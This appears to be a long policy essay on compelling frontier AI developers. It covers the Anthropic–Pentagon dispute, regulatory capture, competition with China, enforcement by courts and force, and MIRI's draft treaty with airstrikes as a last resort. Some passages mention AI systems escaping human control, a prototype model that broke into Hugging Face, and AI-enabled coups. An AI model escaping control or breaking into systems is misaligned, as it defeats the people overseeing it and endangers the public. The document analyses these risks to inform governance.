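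On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

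### What the dispute shows about compulsion

Here the state used its power to make a developer less cautious, whereas arguments for compelling developers usually assume that the state wants more caution than the company does. Less than four months later, the same administration used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models because it thought their safeguards were too weak.

Opponents of compulsion can fairly conclude that a licensing agency would give officials another way to pressure developers. An official who wanted an unrestricted model could hint that the developer's next licence depended on it, and few companies would risk a year's revenue by refusing. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that setting them is as urgent as restraining the companies.

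Supporters of compulsion draw the opposite lesson. Officials did all this without an AI safety law, using statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, and they will keep those powers whether or not a safety law passes. A new law could at least set standards, require a hearing and forbid officials to punish a developer for keeping a safeguard. The dispute also shows a weakness in voluntary commitments, since a company that promises restraint may have to resist pressure from its own government as well as from its competitors.

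Both readings have merit. The case began with a customer's contract dispute, so it is weak evidence of how a civilian safety regulator would behave. It is stronger evidence that officials will stretch a power when they badly want something.

### Regulatory capture and independent agencies

Companies have more reason to influence a regulator than the public has to protect it. Suppose a licensing rule keeps newcomers out and lets five developers charge an extra $5 billion a year in total, at a cost of $20 each to 250 million people. Each developer gains $1 billion and can sensibly spend millions lobbying for the rule, but hardly anyone loses enough to make opposing it worth their time.

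Regulatory capture can also happen without lobbying, because the people who best understand frontier models have mostly worked for the developers and may hope to do so again. A captured licensing agency could be worse than none, because the public would trust its approvals and rivals of the developers that captured it would need its permission to compete.

The usual remedy is an independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms and whose only task is safety. Until 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then gave regulation to a separate commission, because an agency with both jobs has a reason to overlook safety problems. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a warning system for AI modelled on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The groups that respond to a developer's reports would be independent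 of that developer, and members who worked for it would have to stand aside.

Such rules deal well with direct conflicts of interest. They do less about an examiner who hopes for a job in the industry next year, so the law would also need waiting periods and salaries that let the agency keep good staff. The rules offer the least protection against the president. In 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allowed dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. Mehta notes that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse even the 2023 tightening of America's system for identifying financial firms whose collapse would endanger the economy. An agency's independence is therefore worth having, but mainly because it protects against pressure from companies.

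### Official mistakes and judicial review

Honest officials can also misunderstand the technology. The Pentagon's memorandum warned that Claude might "drift" and get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. According to undisputed evidence in the California case, a model doesn't change after delivery, and Anthropic can alter it only by training a replacement. An agency that made a similar mistake when writing a safety rule might overlook a real danger and order developers to guard against one that doesn't exist.

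Judicial review is the standard safeguard, and the Anthropic cases are a good test of it. It worked in California, where a judge suspended the measures within a month, made the government produce its reasons and found that they did not support its actions. But the full ruling took almost six months, long enough for several new models to appear. A different court in Washington, reviewing a closely related decision, deferred to the secretary and granted the company no relief.

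Judges have difficulty with technical evidence, and they defer most when the government invokes national security, which it could do in almost any dispute about frontier AI. A law could strengthen judicial review by setting a deadline for the court, requiring officials to publish their reasons where they safely can, and letting judges appoint their own technical experts. Review would then protect well against careless orders, though it would remain much less reliable in wartime.

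### A government that controls frontier AI

A state could go from regulating frontier AI to controlling it without deciding to. Strict licensing might leave only two or three developers, all dependent on government contracts, and the president might take charge of them in a crisis. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government brought the development of human-level AI into a single project. Read literally, the Defense Production Act might let the president claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute this.

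Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a leader needs. Anthropic's two conditions addressed this problem, since a government would most need surveillance and armed force to rule without consent.

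Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or block the training of new models. Auditors would examine the project from inside, staff could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative, and planners would prepare for insiders trying to seize power. These measures would help against a reckless manager or a small group of conspirators, but much less against a president who chose the board's members and kept its work secret. Congress would therefore need to share the power to appoint members and see the audits.

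A law could also limit misuse by stating a narrow purpose, so that officials could restrict a model only to prevent catastrophic harm, and never to get better contract terms or make a developer remove a safeguard. But the 2010 supply-chain law had a narrow purpose too, and officials used it against a company in San Francisco that had refused a contract clause. The limit held only because a judge enforced it. A list of forbidden uses would be harder to misinterpret than a general purpose, because it would leave a court less to interpret.

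An expiry date would make Congress vote again to keep a power. The Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance after the September 2001 attacks, gives mixed evidence that this works. Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. But after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the approaching expiry of another provision in 2015 forced a vote, and Congress ended the programme. The deadline mattered because the public had found out what officials were doing, so an expiry date needs regular public reports to go with it. A deadlocked Congress might also let a useful safety law lapse just as models became more dangerous.

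### Unchecked private power

All these safeguards restrain the state, and a critic can fairly ask what restrains the developers. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the Pentagon by arguing that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Rightly or wrongly, Elon Musk made such a decision without having been elected to do so when he refused Ukraine's request in 2022 to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a naval drone attack.

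Worry about companies' power grows as AI becomes more powerful. If a company built superintelligence, its executives might be able to do most of what people fear from a government, and the First Amendment and due process would not bind them, because those protections apply to the state. Companies can't tax, conscript or imprison anyone, and today they have competitors, but competition would protect the public much less if one developer got far ahead.

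This is a strong argument against leaving developers alone, but it does little to justify giving their power to a president or a defence secretary. Legislators can limit both developers and the executive. Congress could decide by statute whether the military may let an AI system kill without human approval, and whether agencies may use one for mass surveillance of Americans. If it prohibited both uses, the two conditions would be law, and the Pentagon could no longer call them a company's veto.

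## Whether a country should bind its developers when rivals may not

If Congress outlawed mass surveillance by AI, the statute would bind the Pentagon and American developers but not China's government or developers. Laws on testing, licences and shutdowns have the same limit. Many opponents of compulsion consider this decisive, because a country that restrains its own developers may cede the technology to a rival.

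### The competition objection

The objection runs as follows.

1. Binding a country's developers by law slows them down.
2. Developers in rival countries will not slow down.
3. The country will therefore lose its lead or fall further behind.
4. Falling behind would be worse than the danger the law removes.
5. So the law is unwise, even if it would otherwise be just.

Someone who accepts this objection can still believe that governments must protect people and may coerce developers. The objection is only that this use of the power would backfire.

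President Trump has repeatedly argued that America must stay ahead of China in AI. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Musk and Altman agreed. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump responded the next day by saying that America led China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He also thought that winning would help to deal with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing America's edge would be a national security threat. Two months later Trump told CBS that if the United States doesn't have superior AI, "China's going to have it", according to KTRH's *On "60 Minutes" Trump Takes Election Blame, Explains Vital Race with China* (2026).

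In September Trump added that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". That is a different argument, because if the dangers aren't real, a costly safety law is a mistake whatever China does.

The Trump administration hasn't always prioritized keeping America's AI lead over China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Those sales could shrink the lead more than a disclosure law would.

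### The American lead and what rules would cost it

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The gap looks smaller in some later results. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, a Chinese commentary, points out that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came fourth of 189 models in an independent ranking after its release in July, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhou favours China's approach and picks tests on which Chinese models did well. Comparisons of public models also leave out those that American developers are still testing in private, such as the prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

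Because a lead of several months is short, the design of a law matters a great deal. The table assumes that the lead is seven months and that Chinese developers keep their present pace.

| What the law does | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|
| Requires reports that occupy 100 extra staff | Almost none |
| Delays each release by 45 days, while the developer keeps training its next model | The lead in released models falls once, to about five and a half months |
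| Slows all research by 10% | The lead disappears in just under six years |
| Stops all frontier training | The lead disappears in seven months |

If the 100 staff cost $500,000 each, the total is $50 million a year, or 0.1% of revenue for the developer in the earlier examples with $50 billion in sales. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development costs, partly because companies already assess risks when they plan a large training run. Belfield supports regulation, though, and this is a forecast; nobody has yet published good figures on what the new laws cost. Still, the reporting duties in California's law would have to cost far more than they appear to before they could determine who wins a race with China.

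Security rules might even lengthen the lead, because the months of work that go into a new model give its developer no advantage if a rival can steal the weights. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which no developer had reached the third level in 2024. That level is likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but keeping out a hostile state requires a higher one.

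Chinese developers also learn from American models, so their pace depends partly on the leader's. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers as training data for their own models. If having less to copy slows these developers down, the last two rows of the table overstate the loss.

The first premise is therefore true of a pause but barely true of a reporting law. People who use the competition objection against every form of compulsion ignore the difference between a $50 million expense and a shutdown.

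### Whether developers leave

A developer could also escape a law by moving, and companies often threaten to. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since California passed SB 53.

Developers would gain little by moving abroad, because many of these laws apply to any product sold in the country. The EU's rules cover any developer that sells a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model, so a company can escape them only by giving up its European customers. Some have done so temporarily. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could interpret images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its dispute was mainly over the use of Europeans' personal data, so the case is weak evidence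 about safety rules, but it shows that regulation can keep a product from the public.

Zhou reports that in April 2026 OpenAI suspended a project in north-east England that would have used between 8,000 and 31,000 AI chips, and said it would go ahead when energy costs and regulatory conditions were right. British industrial electricity cost about four times as much as American, and a grid connection could take three to eight years. Britain had no binding law on frontier models, so the suspension is better evidence of the effect of power prices than of the effect of such a law.

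The chip supply also limits relocation. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas every item on the international control list for nuclear technology has at least six manufacturers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A country that wanted to attract developers with lax rules would need gigawatts of spare electricity and chips that the United States and its allies could refuse to supply. The Gulf states come closest to having both. The United Arab Emirates is building a vast data centre campus with OpenAI as a customer, but it needs American export licences for the chips.

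The risk that developers will relocate is therefore a serious concern for a small country with expensive electricity, but it is a much weaker reason for the United States not to bind its developers, at least while it is willing to use its control over chips.

### China's promised law and the *Qiushi* essay

The second premise is about what China will do. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency announced that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use. According to Ifeng's *China Fits AI With a "Safety Valve"* (2026), an official, Wang Ruomeng, said developers would have to manage risks better and disclose dangers, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised to lighten the burden with transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision and looser rules.

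The agency had made much the same pledge in July (TMTPost's *Planning Agency to Speed Up the AI Law*). The legislature's 2026 plan lists AI among the subjects on which officials should research and draft laws, with debate to follow if circumstances allow (Legal Daily's *Put Encouraging Innovation and Supporting Development First*, 2026). China still had no single national AI statute in November (Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation*, 2026).

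But China also binds its developers by law. Since August 2023, those offering chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. This is closer to prior approval than anything in American federal law, though its main purpose is to control political content. China has also drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (Yan, 2026).

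Two weeks after the announcement, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that sounded much like Western warnings about superintelligence. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warns that AI might rapidly improve itself in an intelligence explosion, develop goals that people never intended and even threaten human survival, and that no country could manage such risks alone. *Qiushi*'s *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026) repeated the passage online on 27 November. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

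Qing Yuan's essay is not binding, and China gains diplomatically by looking responsible. Qing Yuan also complains about a country that keeps imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, plainly meaning the United States. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Escapes Control?* (Zhong, 2026), an earlier commentary on the journal's website, calls European rules bad for innovation and American policy too careless about safety, so Beijing may want something between the two. Still, the party would have little reason to publish such warnings if it meant to dismiss the danger.

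Ifeng reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

China regulates its AI developers, but it has not been shown that China would slow them down, and the commercial pressure against doing so is strong. Chinese open models made up 17.1% of the world's downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones, according to a study cited by Ifeng. No American law could recall one of these Chinese models if it turned out to be dangerous.

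### When the danger is loss of control

The fourth premise is most convincing when AI is a weapon. If China had a model that could find flaws in the software running America's power grid, and America had nothing comparable, only America would be harmed, so slowing down would resemble disarming alone.

A system that escaped human control would endanger people everywhere, including in the country that built it, so Americans have as much reason to fear an American one as a Chinese one. Whether a country should bind its developers therefore depends on how careful each country would be, as well as on which would be first to build a system capable of escaping.

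Suppose the first country to build superintelligence determines what happens to everyone. Suppose also that, without a law, the home country has a 90% chance of being first and a 4% chance of losing control if it is. Its rival is more careless and would have an 8% chance of losing control if it were first. A light law lowers the home country's chance of losing control to 1%, but also lowers its chance of being first to 80%. A heavy law lowers its chance of losing control to 0.5% and its chance of being first to 50%.

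| | Home country is first | Danger if it is | Danger if the rival is first | Overall danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 90% | 4% | 8% | 4.4% |
| Light law | 80% | 1% | 8% | 2.4% |
| Heavy law | 50% | 0.5% | 8% | 4.25% |

The light law nearly halves the danger even though the rival does nothing. The heavy law achieves almost nothing because it often lets the careless rival win. If the rival's danger were 12%, the heavy law would raise the overall danger from 4.8% to 6.25%. If the rival's danger were only 4%, the same as the home country's without a law, the heavy law would cut the overall danger from 4% to 2.25%. These figures are invented, but they show that a supporter of the competition objection needs evidence that the rival is more reckless and that the law would erase a large part of the home country's lead.

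Trump's claim that winning would help with the risks is right only if developers can use some of their lead for safety. A developer that is seven months ahead can spend three months on testing and still be first. If the government treats any such use of the lead as a surrender, the lead offers no protection against loss of control.

The objection fails more completely if nobody can control superintelligence. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the directors of the UK AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 that nobody has found a way to make a model reliably do what its developers want. If that remains true of far more capable systems, the country that built superintelligence first would cause the disaster. But a country that stopped alone would postpone the disaster only by about the length of its lead, so this is a better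 argument for an agreement between countries than for a ban in one country.

Many people fear both extinction and life under a foreign power's superintelligence. Someone who thinks such a life would be nearly as bad as extinction would accept a higher risk of extinction to avoid it, while someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse would not. Measuring how far China lags in AI can't settle that disagreement.

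### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Other governments have had to decide whether to wait for the two leaders, and the EU decided not to. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 with safety duties for the largest models, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Japan's 2025 law relies on cooperation and has no penalties.

Britain has promised binding rules for longer than most countries but still has none. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how Conservative governments told existing regulators to supervise the uses of AI lightly and did not regulate its development. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Britain founded its safety institute and hosted the Bletchley Park summit, but passed no law on frontier models. In 2024, the Labour Party won an election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for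 "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In February 2025, *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration.

In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated in November that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

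- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The announcement mentions no penalties or AI bill, though Britain's safety institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

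There is a reasonable case for this order. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks America's influence over the industry, the EU's large market and China's economic weight. A British statute couldn't control a model that a company trains in Texas. Negotiating through the G20 would involve both the American and Chinese governments.

But international agreement may take a long time, since the G20 works by consensus and any member can weaken the text. Parliament could require incident reports and outside checks from Google DeepMind, which is in London, without other countries' agreement. California already requires incident reports, with little apparent harm to its developers. Burnham's government isn't waiting for other countries on cybersecurity, either. It plans a law that will cover data centres, require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours and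 raise fines for companies that cut corners. Ritchie and colleagues favour a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, which Britain could set up while international talks continue.

### Rules that bind once others adopt them

Much of the industry's support for slowing down depends on others doing the same. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of Western developers asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI progress.

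A country that would accept limits if its rivals did could write that condition into law. Congress, for example, could pass a limit on frontier training that takes effect only when the president certifies that China has adopted an equivalent one. As in the race between companies, both sides may gain if both are bound. A conditional law lets a country commit itself without the risk of being the only one bound.

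The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, is an encouraging precedent. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals, had ratified it. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But manufacturers could develop substitutes fairly quickly, whereas an AI developer has no substitute for a more capable model.

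This design answers the second premise because the law binds nobody until the rival accepts it too. But it also protects nobody until then, so it would be a poor way to introduce incident reports or secure testing, which are worth having even if China does nothing. For a moderately burdensome rule, a country could instead pass a law that binds at once but lapses after two years if the rival hasn't followed.

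Someone must also decide whether two laws are equivalent. A Chinese statute might match an American one word for word while officials quietly exempted a favoured company, and each government would suspect the other of doing this. The condition therefore depends on inspections, but neither country has yet agreed to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. A president who disliked the law could also refuse to certify that the two were equivalent.

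Even so, having a conditional law ready would give American negotiators a definite offer to make. It is also a cheap way to keep options open. Clark's *Import AI 473* summarises advice from RAND that the United States should spend money now to do so, because nobody knows which strategy towards superintelligence is best.

Belfield proposes a stronger incentive, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a country could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier developers. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would randomly check that chips were where their owners claimed. Withholding chips is a much milder sanction than using force against a country that breaks a treaty, and suppliers could apply it early.

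The scheme would work well against relocation. A Gulf state that wanted to attract developers would need chips, so it would have to adopt the rules those developers were trying to avoid. It would work less well on China, which is already under American export controls and is learning to do without foreign chips. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes a Chinese project that makes it easier to use AI to write faster software for Huawei's chips. Qing Yuan's complaint suggests that Beijing would see a new condition on chips as another attempt to hold China back. Beijing might be more receptive to an offer to relax the existing controls in exchange for verified safety rules, but American officials would object that the same chips can serve the Chinese military. The offer also loses value with every unconditional sale of H200s and every improvement in Huawei's products.

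Belfield's proposal assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous numbers of advanced chips, and he says it would be much less attractive if better methods reduced that need. The threat of losing access to chips would also do little to make the United States regulate its own developers, because it designs most of the chips itself. Taiwan manufactures the chips and the Netherlands supplies the machines used to make them, but neither is likely to cut off the country it relies on for its defence.

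## Police and military enforcement

A government or company that loses access to chips can still refuse to comply. The last resort is then physical force, by police at home and armed forces abroad. The police act under judges whose authority the developer accepts in the rest of its business. No judge has that kind of authority over a foreign government, so force abroad needs a separate justification.

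### From a fine to an arrest

Suppose Congress has passed the AI Kill Switch Act and officials order a developer to switch off a model. The model earns $60 million a day, so the developer keeps it running and pays the $20 million daily fine. The government could then take the following steps.

1. It asks a federal judge for an injunction. The developer can argue that the shutdown order is unlawful, and the case ends there if the judge agrees.
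2. If the developer disobeys the injunction, the judge can hold it in contempt of court and impose new fines that grow until it obeys.
3. The judge can jail executives who are able to obey and refuse, but must release them once they comply.
4. The judge can order the cloud firm that hosts the model to disconnect it.
5. With a warrant, federal officers can enter the data centre, switch off the machines and seize them.
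6. The officers can arrest anyone who obstructs them.

Contempt fines can quickly make defiance unprofitable. In 2023 a federal judge fined Twitter $50,000 for the first day it failed to hand over data from Donald Trump's account, and doubled the fine each day after that. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. On the same schedule, the fine for the twentieth day would have been $26 billion.

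An order to a developer's cloud provider would often make a raid unnecessary, because the firms that rent hardware to OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to risk jail for a model they don't own. A developer with its own data centres, such as Google, could hold out longer. Seizing a data centre would also hurt innocent customers. When American authorities shut down the file-sharing site Megaupload in 2012, ordinary users lost access to their files. Even if officers seized every machine, they might miss a copy of the weights on a portable hard drive.

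Large American companies are unlikely to resist this far. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons for the export order of June 2026 but withdrew both models within hours. Enforcement is more likely to fail because it is slow. Even an urgent court case can take days, and a developer that expected to finish a decisive model within a week might accept a week's fines. A shutdown law would therefore need to let officials disconnect a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, as Chicago's inspectors could when they found rotting poultry.

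### Lawful force and private violence

When people say that all law rests on force, they mean the arrest at the end of this chain. Yudkowsky thinks supporters of a law should admit this. In an addendum to his 2023 article in TIME, he credits George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein with teaching him to be frank about the downsides of a policy. He adds that threatening force without having to use it is not very different, morally, from using it. On this view, someone who supports a fine for training a forbidden model must also be willing to defend jailing a person who won't stop.

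The claim is right about what happens to people who keep refusing, but it explains less about why most people obey. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed more than 1,500 people in Chicago in the 1980s and found that belief in the law's legitimacy influenced their obedience more than fear of punishment did. The law also limits the force police can use. Since 1985, American officers have been allowed to shoot a fleeing suspect only if they have good reason to think the suspect is dangerous.

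Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful force and private violence depends on whether people can predict the force and avoid it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he says that lawful force comes from a few sources, such as a country, a state and a city, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. An executive who fears prison can stop training the forbidden model. But nobody can learn the rules of every stranger who might turn violent, such as the person who threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house shortly before the essay appeared.

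The organised movements for a ban on superintelligence reject private violence. Yudkowsky writes that their leaders begged supporters to stay peaceful both before and after the attack, while some people who want faster AI development taunted them for not being violent.

He also argues that private violence could not stop AI. If one company collapsed, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him. If a researcher died, someone else would make a different discovery a few months later, and AI would keep advancing. Only a rule that applied everywhere could work. An attack on one person or building doesn't create such a rule, and it loses the movement the public sympathy it needs to get one.

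A reader who replied to the essay objected that closing one leading laboratory might gain several months in which to pass a law. But an attack would make the law less likely, so those months would probably be wasted. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Those campaigns mostly tried to overthrow governments or expel occupiers, so the figures are only a rough guide to a dispute over technology.

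A person who attacks an AI researcher wrongs the victim even if the attack slows AI down, so the case against private violence shouldn't depend only on whether it works. The attacker also acts on his own estimate of the danger, and no judge checks whether he has the facts right. Courts make mistakes too, but the accused can respond to the charges before being punished.

A more serious objection to Yudkowsky's distinction is that states can be as unpredictable as criminals. Another reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, who lives in Russia, wrote that its laws are so broad that everyone breaks some of them, so the authorities can punish whomever they like. Obeying the law protects nobody in such a country. American officials have come close to acting this arbitrarily. Anthropic could not have avoided the June 2026 export order by following the rules, because the order contained no standard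 for it to meet.

Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by limiting his claim to a state that works well. His test is a good one, but a state can fail it. It supports force under published rules, with a way to comply and a court to appeal to, but not force used on an official's whim. It also poses a problem for a worldwide ban, which would have to operate in countries where people already have good reason to distrust the law.

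### The airstrike proposal

In March 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking developers to pause training their largest models for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. His article in TIME called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for militaries. Under his proposal, governments would track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, he wrote, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

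The article also said that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a proposal to use nuclear weapons. Two days later Yudkowsky explained that he meant a conventional strike, which the other country might answer with nuclear weapons. He supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. Starting a nuclear war differs morally from risking that an opponent will start one, but that difference would not reduce the harm to people in a city hit in retaliation.

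Yudkowsky wanted the threat to destroy data centres to be explicit so that nobody would have to carry it out. Wars often start when one government misjudges what another will fight over. Saddam Hussein, for example, seems to have misread American diplomats before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. A country has little reason to build a data centre if it is certain that the data centre will be destroyed.

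An airstrike can help only if outsiders can see dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies this as the key assumption behind the proposal. The assumption is reasonable while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in a few enormous buildings, but it would be much less so if a country could do the same work with several hundred chips in a basement.

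### The draft treaty

The institute has since developed the idea into a full treaty, written by Scher and colleagues, that would halt progress towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, and a technical body would carry out inspections and update the limits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists the main limits as follows.

- Training with more than 10^24 operations is forbidden.
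- Training with more than 10^22 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Further training of an existing model is forbidden above 10^23 operations.
- Owners must move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.

The limits on chips and training work together. An H100 running at about half its top speed for a common numerical precision performs roughly 5 × 10^14 operations a second. Sixteen would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and about four years to reach the threshold for forbidden training. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore easily break the reporting rule, but would struggle to train a forbidden model before anyone noticed.

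The ceiling is low by today's standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took four times as many operations as the ceiling allows. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones of that size. The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods would make smaller training runs more dangerous.

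If one country suspects another of cheating, the draft provides for increasingly severe responses.

| Stage | What the draft allows |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors enter a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request, up to 20 times a year in each country |
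| Finding of a violation | The council can require more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions |
| "Protective Actions" | A member can sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved |

Force must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it must also be a last resort after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to change a government or take territory. These conditions make the threatened force more predictable, in line with Yudkowsky's test.

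The draft is weakest when the United States or China is the suspect. A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole council, and both countries sit on it, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft bases its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, and the accused country has no vote. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the two countries' spies, interviews with researchers and asylum for whistleblowers.

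The rules on force have a similar gap. Any member may use force on "credible evidence", and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. If the council must be unanimous to find an attack unjustified, as its general rule implies, the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves. Smaller countries would have reason to fear that the two leading countries would enforce the rules against everyone but themselves.

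A member of the treaty could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large computing clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even then, other members could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms fit the drafters' belief that one defector could kill everyone, but few governments have ever signed a treaty so hard to leave.

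### What international law allows

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says its drafters are not well versed in international law. This matters most in the section on force. The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. But a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorise force to deal with a threat to peace.

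The draft relies on self-defence and claims that the scale and speed of the danger may justify acting before an attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen. The traditional standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires a need for self-defence that leaves no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Some governments, including Britain's, now also consider whether the state will get another chance to prevent the attack. That reading supports the draft's claim, because there might not be another chance after a superintelligence escaped.

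A data centre that might lose control of its model isn't attacking anyone, and its owners may sincerely believe that it is safe. The closest precedent for bombing a hazard rather than an enemy may be the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck in international waters to burn off the oil, and no government protested. But the ship was derelict and undefended, and international lawyers do not accept that this kind of necessity excuses an attack on another country's territory.

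Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in Iraq is a closer test case. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the unfinished reactor, which Israel believed would produce material for nuclear weapons. Israel claimed self-defence and argued that bombing a working reactor later would have spread radioactive material. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It noted that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. It imposed no sanctions on Israel.

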